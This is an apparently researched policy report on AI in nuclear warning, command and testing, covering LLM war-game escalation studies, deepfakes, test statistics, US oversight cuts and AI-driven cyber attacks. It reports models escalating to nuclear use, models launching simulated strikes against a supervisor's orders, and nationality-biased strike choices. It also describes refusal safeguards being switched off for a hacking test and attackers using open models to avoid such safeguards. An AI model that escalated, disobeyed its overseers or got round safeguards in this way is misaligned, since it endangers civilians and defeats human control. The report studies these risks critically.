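*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, produced headlines in February 2026 about AI's readiness to use nuclear weapons. In the study, three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

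Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player was told.

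Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces in a limited area. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme.

"Use" meant any action at or above a certain rung on the ladder of options. Nuclear alerts and demonstrations were below it and didn't count. A threat of strategic attack was above it, though in one game Claude described that option as "staying below actual nuclear use". The paper may therefore have counted some of the 20 games as nuclear use when a model only made a threat. The announcement from the university, King's College London, was more cautious than the paper and said that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios.

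The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. They calmed crises only by reducing the violence. Nuclear threats also rarely worked, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

The finding most relevant to a real president is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, a model tested without time pressure could look safe for a job where time pressure is normal.

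### Why the games don't predict policy

Panda and Reddie, who both work on nuclear war games, argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models but little about human leaders. Their paper *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) finds the escalation unsurprising given the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach a training set.

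The rules may also have encouraged escalation. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Players did not have to deal with the consequences of escalation afterwards.

Another experiment supports this explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers can't be sure why their results differed from Payne's.

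Earlier studies had also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders. So the tendency to escalate isn't unique to Payne's game, although launching a simulated strike is very different from giving advice in a warning centre.

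Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models were already advising human strategists, though nobody was giving chatbots the keys to missile silos. He doesn't claim that governments will behave like his models, and his games are a poor forecast of policy, but they show that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use a war game run with language models to guide policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Such games are better used to find faults in the models that might give advice.

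### Newer models

The largest recent test gives lower figures. On 3 December 2026, Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published results from testing eight frontier models on 151 scenarios written by experts. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time in the crisis scenarios, and others 8%. The announcement doesn't name the models.

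These results may be consistent with Payne's. His games involved about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an 8% chance of being a nuclear option, about 92% of games that long would include at least one. This is only a rough comparison, because choices in a real game depend on each other and the two studies define nuclear options differently. But it shows how a model can look restrained in single answers and still escalate over a long crisis.

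The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions on average, with individual models ranging from 25% to 72%. A president's staff could get different advice by asking again, but they might ask only once if they were in a hurry.

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Scale AI says its benchmark can't show whether such differences come from bias in the models or from legitimate differences between the scenarios. Adding sentences that increased the pressure for a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

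The writer Samuel Fitoussi found a more troubling difference in an informal test of models from five companies (*I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, 2026). In one scenario, the models had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians but kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when those civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of it. One writer's experiment with a conventional strike is thin evidence about nuclear advice, but it is a reason to test each model separately and to swap the countries' names when doing so.

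### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

A forger can change how officers interpret a warning system's alarms without having access to the system. In the earlier example, a single alarm had a 9% chance of being real when one event in 10,000 was an attack, and a 91% chance when one in 100 was. A convincing fake video of an enemy leader ordering an attack could make officers think the chance was 91% when it was still 9%.

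Fake material spread in both India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, during their conflict in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 10 May. During the conflict, hundreds of thousands of people viewed an AI-altered video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister praised his country's air force in parliament and cited a British newspaper front page that turned out to be fake.

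A more dangerous rumour was that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons site at Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied striking the site, and the IAEA said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The rumour didn't depend on AI, but someone could have used AI to fake pictures of the damage. Pakistan's leaders could check their own site, but foreign governments had to rely on other evidence. The Arms Control Association says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the war, so a strike on such a site was plausible enough to need checking.

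No public evidence shows that false material affected either country's nuclear forces, but according to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

Fake satellite images are a particular worry because governments and journalists use commercial pictures to confirm military movements. In 2021 geographers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used AI to make false satellite images of Tacoma with features borrowed from Seattle and Beijing. A similar method could add missile launchers to a road or remove bomb damage from an airfield. The major powers can compare such images with pictures from their own satellites. States with fewer satellites depend more on commercial companies and allies. The public also depends more on these sources, and it may be demanding retaliation.

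Analysts also have to avoid counting copies as confirmation. If a hundred accounts post the same false image and ten news sites repeat it, there is still only one source. Software that combines intelligence from many places could count each copy separately and report strong agreement. Similarly, two warning systems that share the same AI could appear to confirm each other when both have made the same error.

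### What AI could improve

The case for AI in early warning is strongest where it reduces false alarms. If the software in the example raised a tenth as many false alarms and still detected as many real attacks, an alarm from a single source would be real about 50% of the time instead of 9%. Officers would also have more time to examine each alarm.

According to Agahi, AI could help by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and by looking for strange patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Pattern-checking software might have caught the 1980 fault quickly, since the reported number of missiles kept changing without any matching sensor data. Software trained to recognize sunlight on high clouds might have prevented the Soviet false alarm in 1983.

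AI would have been less likely to help during the 1979 false alarm, because the exercise data imitated a real attack and a system trained to recognise attacks might have confirmed it. Contact with the sensor stations helped, and a modern system would need to preserve that option however good its software became.

Agahi also notes that detecting a launch is easier than judging what it means. In January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a scientific rocket off Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar operators. A better detector would only have confirmed the launch, while a program that checked launch notices might have resolved the alarm in seconds.

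AI therefore looks most useful as an extra check that can cast doubt on an alarm, with the original sensor readings still available through a separate channel. Even then, officers might dismiss a real attack if the software wrongly classified the alarm as a fault. But a mistaken launch can't be undone, while a country whose submarines would survive the attack could still respond after a few minutes of doubt.

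### What a leader must be told

Published policies contain few rules on how AI-derived information should reach a leader. The 2022 American policy requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision. It doesn't require anyone to tell the president that AI helped produce a warning, how often the software is wrong or whether two confirming sources rely on the same AI model. The 2025 defence act and the Senate's launch ban don't require this either, and other nuclear states have published nothing more detailed. Secret procedures may go further. The US military has rules for preventing errors in missile warning, but outsiders can't tell whether they cover AI.

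A better rule could be modelled on Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2007 directive that requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. It was designed for intelligence reports, which people usually have more time to write and read than a missile warning allows. A warning would need a much shorter version, perhaps one sentence on the software's output and another on what each sensor showed without it. Officers would have to agree on the wording and practise it beforehand, because reading each sentence aloud would take up some of the president's ten minutes.

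## Testing AI before it enters nuclear systems

An officer can tell the president how often warning software is wrong only if someone has measured its error rate. Engineers do this through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which shows whether a system does what it should in the conditions where people will use it. Nuclear organisations have long tested warheads, switches and ordinary software this way. AI is harder to test, and the US government is hurrying it into military use while shrinking the Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work.

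### How nuclear systems are certified now

Since 1968, American warhead designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. These limits are too low to verify by testing whole warheads, so designers build in separate safeguards that fail in different ways. If three safeguards each fail at most once in a thousand times, and no single cause can defeat them together, all three will fail at the same time at most once in a billion times. Engineers can test each safeguard a few thousand times and use physics to argue that the three are independent.

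Officials keep checking weapons after they enter service. The United States Code requires the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM to assess each weapon type regularly. It also allows NNSA to set up separate teams to give a laboratory an independent evaluation of its own warheads. If software could arm or launch a weapon, the Air Force has a team independent of the developer search the code for any way it could do so without authorisation. Air Force inspectors also check whether units can store, move, load and lock weapons safely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections*. The Air Force keeps the inspection grades secret, so outsiders can't judge how well this system works.

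These methods depend on the assumptions that the system will behave in service as it did in the test, that engineers can trace a fault to its cause, and that the written requirements cover everything the system has to do.

### What AI changes

The supplier of a commercial language model may replace it several times a year, and a new version can do worse at a task the old one handled well. A buyer in the nuclear sector could insist on a version that stays fixed, but its accuracy might still fall as conditions changed, a problem known as drift. For example, if an enemy introduced a missile with a cooler exhaust, a model trained on data from older missiles might not detect it.

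Faults are also harder to trace in a neural network. In 1980, engineers traced the false alarm to a bad chip and replaced it. A neural network's mistakes come from the combined effect of millions or billions of numbers set during training, so developers usually respond by training it further on new examples. That may fix the mistake, but it can also change how the network behaves on other inputs, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

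More fundamentally, the requirements are incomplete because nobody can fully describe how every possible attack would appear on an infrared sensor, whereas an engineer can specify the voltage at which a switch must stay open. AI testers have to rely on examples, and because frontier models are "spiky", success on one example is weak evidence that a model will succeed on a slightly different one.

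The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in September 2026 that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or can be tested adequately. This is fair for language models and agents but too pessimistic about simpler tools. A small, frozen program that sorts radar tracks gives the same answer every time it gets the same data, and testers can run it millions of times.

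Even a simple program can be vulnerable to an enemy who chooses its inputs. Researchers have shown that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. An enemy might similarly design a decoy to look like a missile, or the reverse. Random trials measure how often software fails by chance, but an enemy who finds a flaw may be able to trigger it deliberately, even if it would otherwise appear once in a million times. Testers therefore also need skilled people to try to fool the system.

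Many nuclear uses of AI would run on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. This makes remote tampering harder and keeps a supplier from changing the model unnoticed. But the supplier can't see the model's mistakes, and outside evaluators need security clearances and a secure room. Test results for the public version of a model may not apply to an isolated copy that has different tools or further training on secret data. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the government may need new ways for operators, evaluators, developers and the national laboratories to work together on such systems.

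### Three million trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, a statistician can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

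| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

One failure would increase the number of trials needed for the last row to about 4.7 million.

A warning system that met a target of one error in a million and judged 1,000 events a day would still make a mistake about every three years. Software tested alone could process three million simulated events in about five weeks at one per second. If each trial needed a crew for half an hour, a single crew working without a break would take about 170 years.

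Warhead designers avoid this problem by multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards. If two AI checks failed independently, each less than once in 1,000 times, they would fail together less than once in a million, and testers would need only about 3,000 trials of each. But engineers have no theory of neural networks that would let them argue for independence, as they can for a warhead's switches. Testers would need about three million trials to show by testing alone that both checks would fail together less than once in a million times. Independence is easier to argue for when the second check isn't AI, for example when an officer looks at the original sensor readings.

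### Why a crisis is hard to rehearse

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Developers could make three million simulated launches by varying 50 recorded ones. But if a flaw depends on something that every version of a recording has in common, testers have only 50 independent chances to find it. If the system passed every test, that would show only that its failure rate is probably below 6%.

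Finding representative trials is harder still. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, and a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of. The designers of the Soviet warning system evidently hadn't thought of the sunlight that caused its false alarm in 1983. Time pressure can also change results, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Payne's war games, so a test without it may not predict how a system will behave in a crisis.

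One partial answer is to run new software alongside the existing warning system for several years without showing its output to the officers on duty. At 1,000 events a day, it would classify three million real events in a little over eight years. This would be excellent evidence of how the software performs in peacetime, but in a war the sensors might be damaged or jammed and the enemy might use decoys. The software would also be eight years old by the end of the test.

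Supporters of AI can reasonably object that Cold War warning systems never passed such a test either, and that they raised false alarms. The fair comparison is between the existing system with AI and without it. This argument works well for software that only adds a check. If the software replaces a sensor team or an independent assessment, there are fewer ways to catch its errors, and the buyer should demand much stronger evidence.

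### Testing the officer and the software together

Participants at the Federation's roundtable wanted testers to evaluate the whole team of people and software. Suppose one in every 10,000 assessments from warning software is false. Kahn and colleagues estimate that West Point cadets accepted wrong advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. If officers accepted false assessments at the cadets' rate, the team would make a mistake once in 125,000 assessments. At the public's rate, it would make one about every 56,000, more than twice as often with the same software.

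These figures probably overstate how well the team would perform in practice, because the AI advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time. Officers who saw one error in 10,000 assessments would have much less reason to be suspicious. Such rare errors are hard to test for. Testers must plant extra errors to observe enough of them in an affordable exercise, but a crew that sees an error every hour will be more alert than one on an ordinary night shift. Planting rare errors in normal shifts would be more realistic, but it could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979.

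The operators also need vetting. The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. In his essay for the Federation, Ankit Panda argues that the programme should expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because some people have reportedly behaved differently after using AI systems. He supports the principle of the programme but notes that it has had lapses.

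### US rules on adoption and testing

None of the main US policies on adopting military AI appears to set a public test standard for nuclear systems. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 12 January 2026 aims to speed up AI adoption. The Federation, which describes the strategy as "AI-First" and says it treats adoption as a race, cites no nuclear provision in it.

President Trump signed a broader memorandum on 5 June, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He told agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", but also to test them rigorously. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard TEVV methods for review. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system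 the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help a buyer of AI for nuclear systems keep a tested model in service.

The word "nuclear" does not appear in the memorandum's public text. The memorandum applies to the Pentagon and other agencies with national security systems, so it covers nuclear forces in general terms. Its classified annex may contain specific nuclear rules.

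The memorandum may also have removed a rule on AI in nuclear decisions. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued its own national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same limit, but its status is uncertain too. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new review because the one from 2018 was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Congress's 2025 statement of policy remains, but it doesn't clearly cover warning and advice.

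Analysts disagree about the June memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it and an executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious administration. Each is partly right, because the memorandum takes a cautious approach to suppliers and foreign rivals but pushes for quick adoption. Its call for "rapid onboarding" of the newest models is a problem for testers, because each new model needs its own trials.

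Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company that thought its model was too unreliable for a nuclear task might therefore hesitate to forbid that use. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for test arrangements.

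Trump also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the policy every year. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but it has no separate standard for nuclear ones and excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as warning software. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the rewrite could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would put stricter testing into law, but mainly for weapons and targeting.

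### The office that tests weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have someone independent of a weapon's buyers judge whether the weapon worked. The office's budget was $348.7 million in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. The administration requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The same request would raise total spending on military research, development and testing by 63%, to $343.7 billion, of which the office would receive about 0.03%.

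Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the office's staff in May 2025, arguing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons. He cut nearly 100 civilian posts, more than half the staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the change could get weapons to troops sooner but risked losing independent oversight.

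Auditors have since found evidence of that loss. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counted 152 programmes due for operational testing, down from 251 a year earlier. GAO found several reasons for the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole drop.

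By August 2026, the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, and two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

None of this concerns a known AI product in nuclear forces. But an AI tool for missile warning would almost certainly be classified, and GAO asked whether the office needs more secure workspace and an explicit duty to oversee classified programmes. The weapons laboratories could help with testing, and the armed services have their own testers. Those testers are separate from the teams that buy equipment, but they belong to the service that wants it. The office was meant to provide a second opinion, which is hard to get elsewhere because the government is short of AI evaluators.

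Civil nuclear regulators have been more open about the gaps in their rules. Nuclear Engineering International describes an analysis that found US guidance insufficient for judging calculations made with AI. The analysis also concluded that AI in a plant's safety systems would need full testing before use, including tests of what happens when the software malfunctions. The Canadian, British and American regulators published shared principles for AI in 2024 (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024)), but these don't specify how many trials are enough.

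### Fail-safe reviews

Testing one tool can miss dangers that arise when several systems interact, even if the tool itself works. A fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear systems as a whole and assesses how well they are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Typical safeguards include coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and rules that prevent anyone from launching alone, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

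*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) notes that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Her committee heard from experts outside government, had people look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and took account of dissenting views. It examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out a genuine order on time. It also considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch.

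Most of the findings remain classified. The best-documented result is that the Navy added coded control devices to its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Little is public about what became of the destruct devices or the other proposals for the command system. Still, the Navy's coded control devices are good evidence that an outside review can lead to change.

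Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning and attack assessment systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, so it could have examined AI in early warning. No public findings show whether the reviewers looked at AI. The review ended in 2024. Berghofer assumed in 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that it had. The initiative is probably better informed, because it helped persuade Congress to order the review. The Trump administration had made no public statement about the results when Berghofer wrote.

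In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Each government could do this without a treaty or a rival's consent, and keep the results secret. The initiative and its partners have held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but taking part does not commit a government to a review. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) similarly recommended including AI in oversight and reviews of the American arsenal.

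France and Britain may already do some of this under other names. French law describes a system of government control that separates the people responsible for the weapons' security from those who would carry out an order, and officials report on it to parliament. Britain has a secretive group that seems to audit its nuclear deterrent for weaknesses. Berghofer considers both countries' safeguards strong, but too little is public to tell whether either has examined AI.

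A review that covered AI would need to start with an inventory of AI tools, including tools outside the nuclear forces whose output reaches those forces. Reviewers could then check whether separate warnings rely on the same model, which would make them less independent, and whether officers could still work if the software were switched off. The main weakness of such reviews is their timing, since thirty years passed between the start of the first American review and the order for the second, while a supplier may replace a language model within months. The Federation suggests that a tool introduced for a low-risk job should need new testing and authorisation before anyone uses it for a more sensitive one. This would be a useful addition because it would catch a maintenance program that gradually came to be used for planning, without waiting for the next full review.

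### Are nuclear organisations too cautious to need this?

The caution of nuclear organisations is a good reason to doubt that they would install untested AI. They demand years of evidence before changing even a switch, so they are unlikely to give a chatbot control of a missile. American missile crews used a command network with eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than many others. Nuclear-armed states have also gone eight decades without an accidental nuclear detonation.

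But strict rules don't guarantee that people follow them. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the weapons were missing for about a day and a half. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests. That year an Independent Review Team visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites to look for problems in leadership, morale and procedures harming the nuclear mission. These failures didn't involve AI, but the same organisations are expected to be cautious enough to keep bad AI out of nuclear systems.

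Officials also apply caution only to the systems they treat as nuclear, which may leave out tools such as software that processes satellite images for targeting. A general-purpose intelligence tool could enter service under the June memorandum's fast timetable and later be used to produce a report for a nuclear commander, without passing any of the tests that a new warhead component would face.

The argument from caution is therefore strongest for warheads and launch controls, where the rules are oldest and AI is least useful. It is weaker for early warning, where even a careful organisation may lack a valid test. It is weakest for intelligence and planning software, because nuclear commanders use the results but don't control how the software is tested.

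## AI-enabled cyber attack on nuclear systems

A government that kept AI out of its nuclear forces would still have to defend them against attackers who use it. AI agents can now find software flaws much faster than people working alone. These flaws are mistakes that let an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent. Software makers issue patches to correct them, but until an organisation installs a patch, anyone who knows about the flaw can try to exploit it.

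Nuclear organisations install patches slowly, often for good reasons. Engineers have to test a change to a reactor's control software and may then have to wait for the next refuelling shutdown, which most plants have only every 18 to 24 months. NC3 has to work all the time, so its operators can't simply switch it off for an update. These delays were less dangerous when few people could find flaws in specialised software. Weapons laboratories, power companies and their suppliers use much of the same office software as everyone else, so a single flaw in a popular product may expose all of them at once.

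### Theft, disruption and interference with command

Most known intrusions into nuclear organisations have involved stealing data. In 2014 hackers stole documents from the company that runs South Korea's reactors and published some of them, including plant designs, but the reactors kept running. Such theft doesn't cause an accident, but stolen designs, staff records and supplier lists can help someone plan a later attack.

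Disrupting a plant is harder, because an attacker has to reach the equipment that controls physical processes and understand it well enough to get past the safeguards. In 2003 a computer worm disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, though the reactor was offline and the worm was not aimed at the plant. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was a deliberate attack that wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

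Interference with nuclear warning or command systems, such as altering sensor data or blocking an order, could do the most harm. No government has publicly confirmed such interference. But even spying on these systems could look like preparation for a first strike, because both begin with gaining the same access.

### The British test

The strongest public evidence of what AI can do to a well-defended network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber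 range* (Zorz, 2026). The designers didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. Their goal was to gain control of the research part of the network, and they started with no passwords.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a 78% success rate would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But at $168 a run, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

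Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI watching for and removing intruders. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections and that the software lacked the latest patches.

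Other differences could make the test either harder or easier than a real attack. Zero Energy is small and lacks the cloud services, real users and forgotten old equipment that can give attackers more openings. AISI also thinks that a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important of these conditions, because 15 hours is plenty of time for an alert team to notice an intruder. But not every organisation has such a team. When US government testers broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

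Results are more modest in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves, is a better guide for power plants. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The exercise has only seven steps, and a reactor also has physical safeguards that don't depend on software.

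### What this implies for isolated networks

Zero Energy suggests that a careful design review is no longer enough to show that a network is secure. The reviewers included some of Britain's best specialists, and the models still found a way through. A nuclear organisation should therefore assume that a capable attacker who gets into its office network may be able to move much further into its systems.

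The test provides little evidence about whether AI could reach a network with no outside connection, because the models started with network access. To enter an isolated network, an attacker would first need an insider, a compromised supplier or an infected device. The strongest models run in data centres, so an agent inside an isolated network would lose contact with the model that directs it. The attacker would have to prepare everything in advance or bring in a smaller model that could run inside the network.

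But isolation is often less complete than people believe. Natanz had no internet connection, but Stuxnet still got in, probably on a USB drive. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) cites a Chatham House finding that the isolation of civil nuclear facilities is a "pervading myth". Isolated systems still need updates, spare parts and visits from contractors, and AI can help an attacker break into the companies that provide them.

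Outsiders can't judge how isolated NC3 is. Federal law requires the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year, but the results are secret. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. That finding covered weapons in general and predates today's AI, but it suggests that replacing old equipment with modern software will not automatically make NC3 safer.

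### More flaws found than fixed

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share has not changed since 2025, the number they exploit has more than doubled too.

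Some large companies are keeping up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, by Krebs on Security. Smaller software projects have fewer people to fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though many reports may have been recent.

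A patch also protects only those who install it. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes helped companies that update their computers automatically, but a plant that has to test every change has to consider each one first.

British officials changed their account of the threat within weeks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws grow as fast as their discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new. The attackers used cheap models published for anyone to run, so the safeguards on the leading companies' products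 did not stop them. The NCSC warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

### The 2025 intrusions at NNSA

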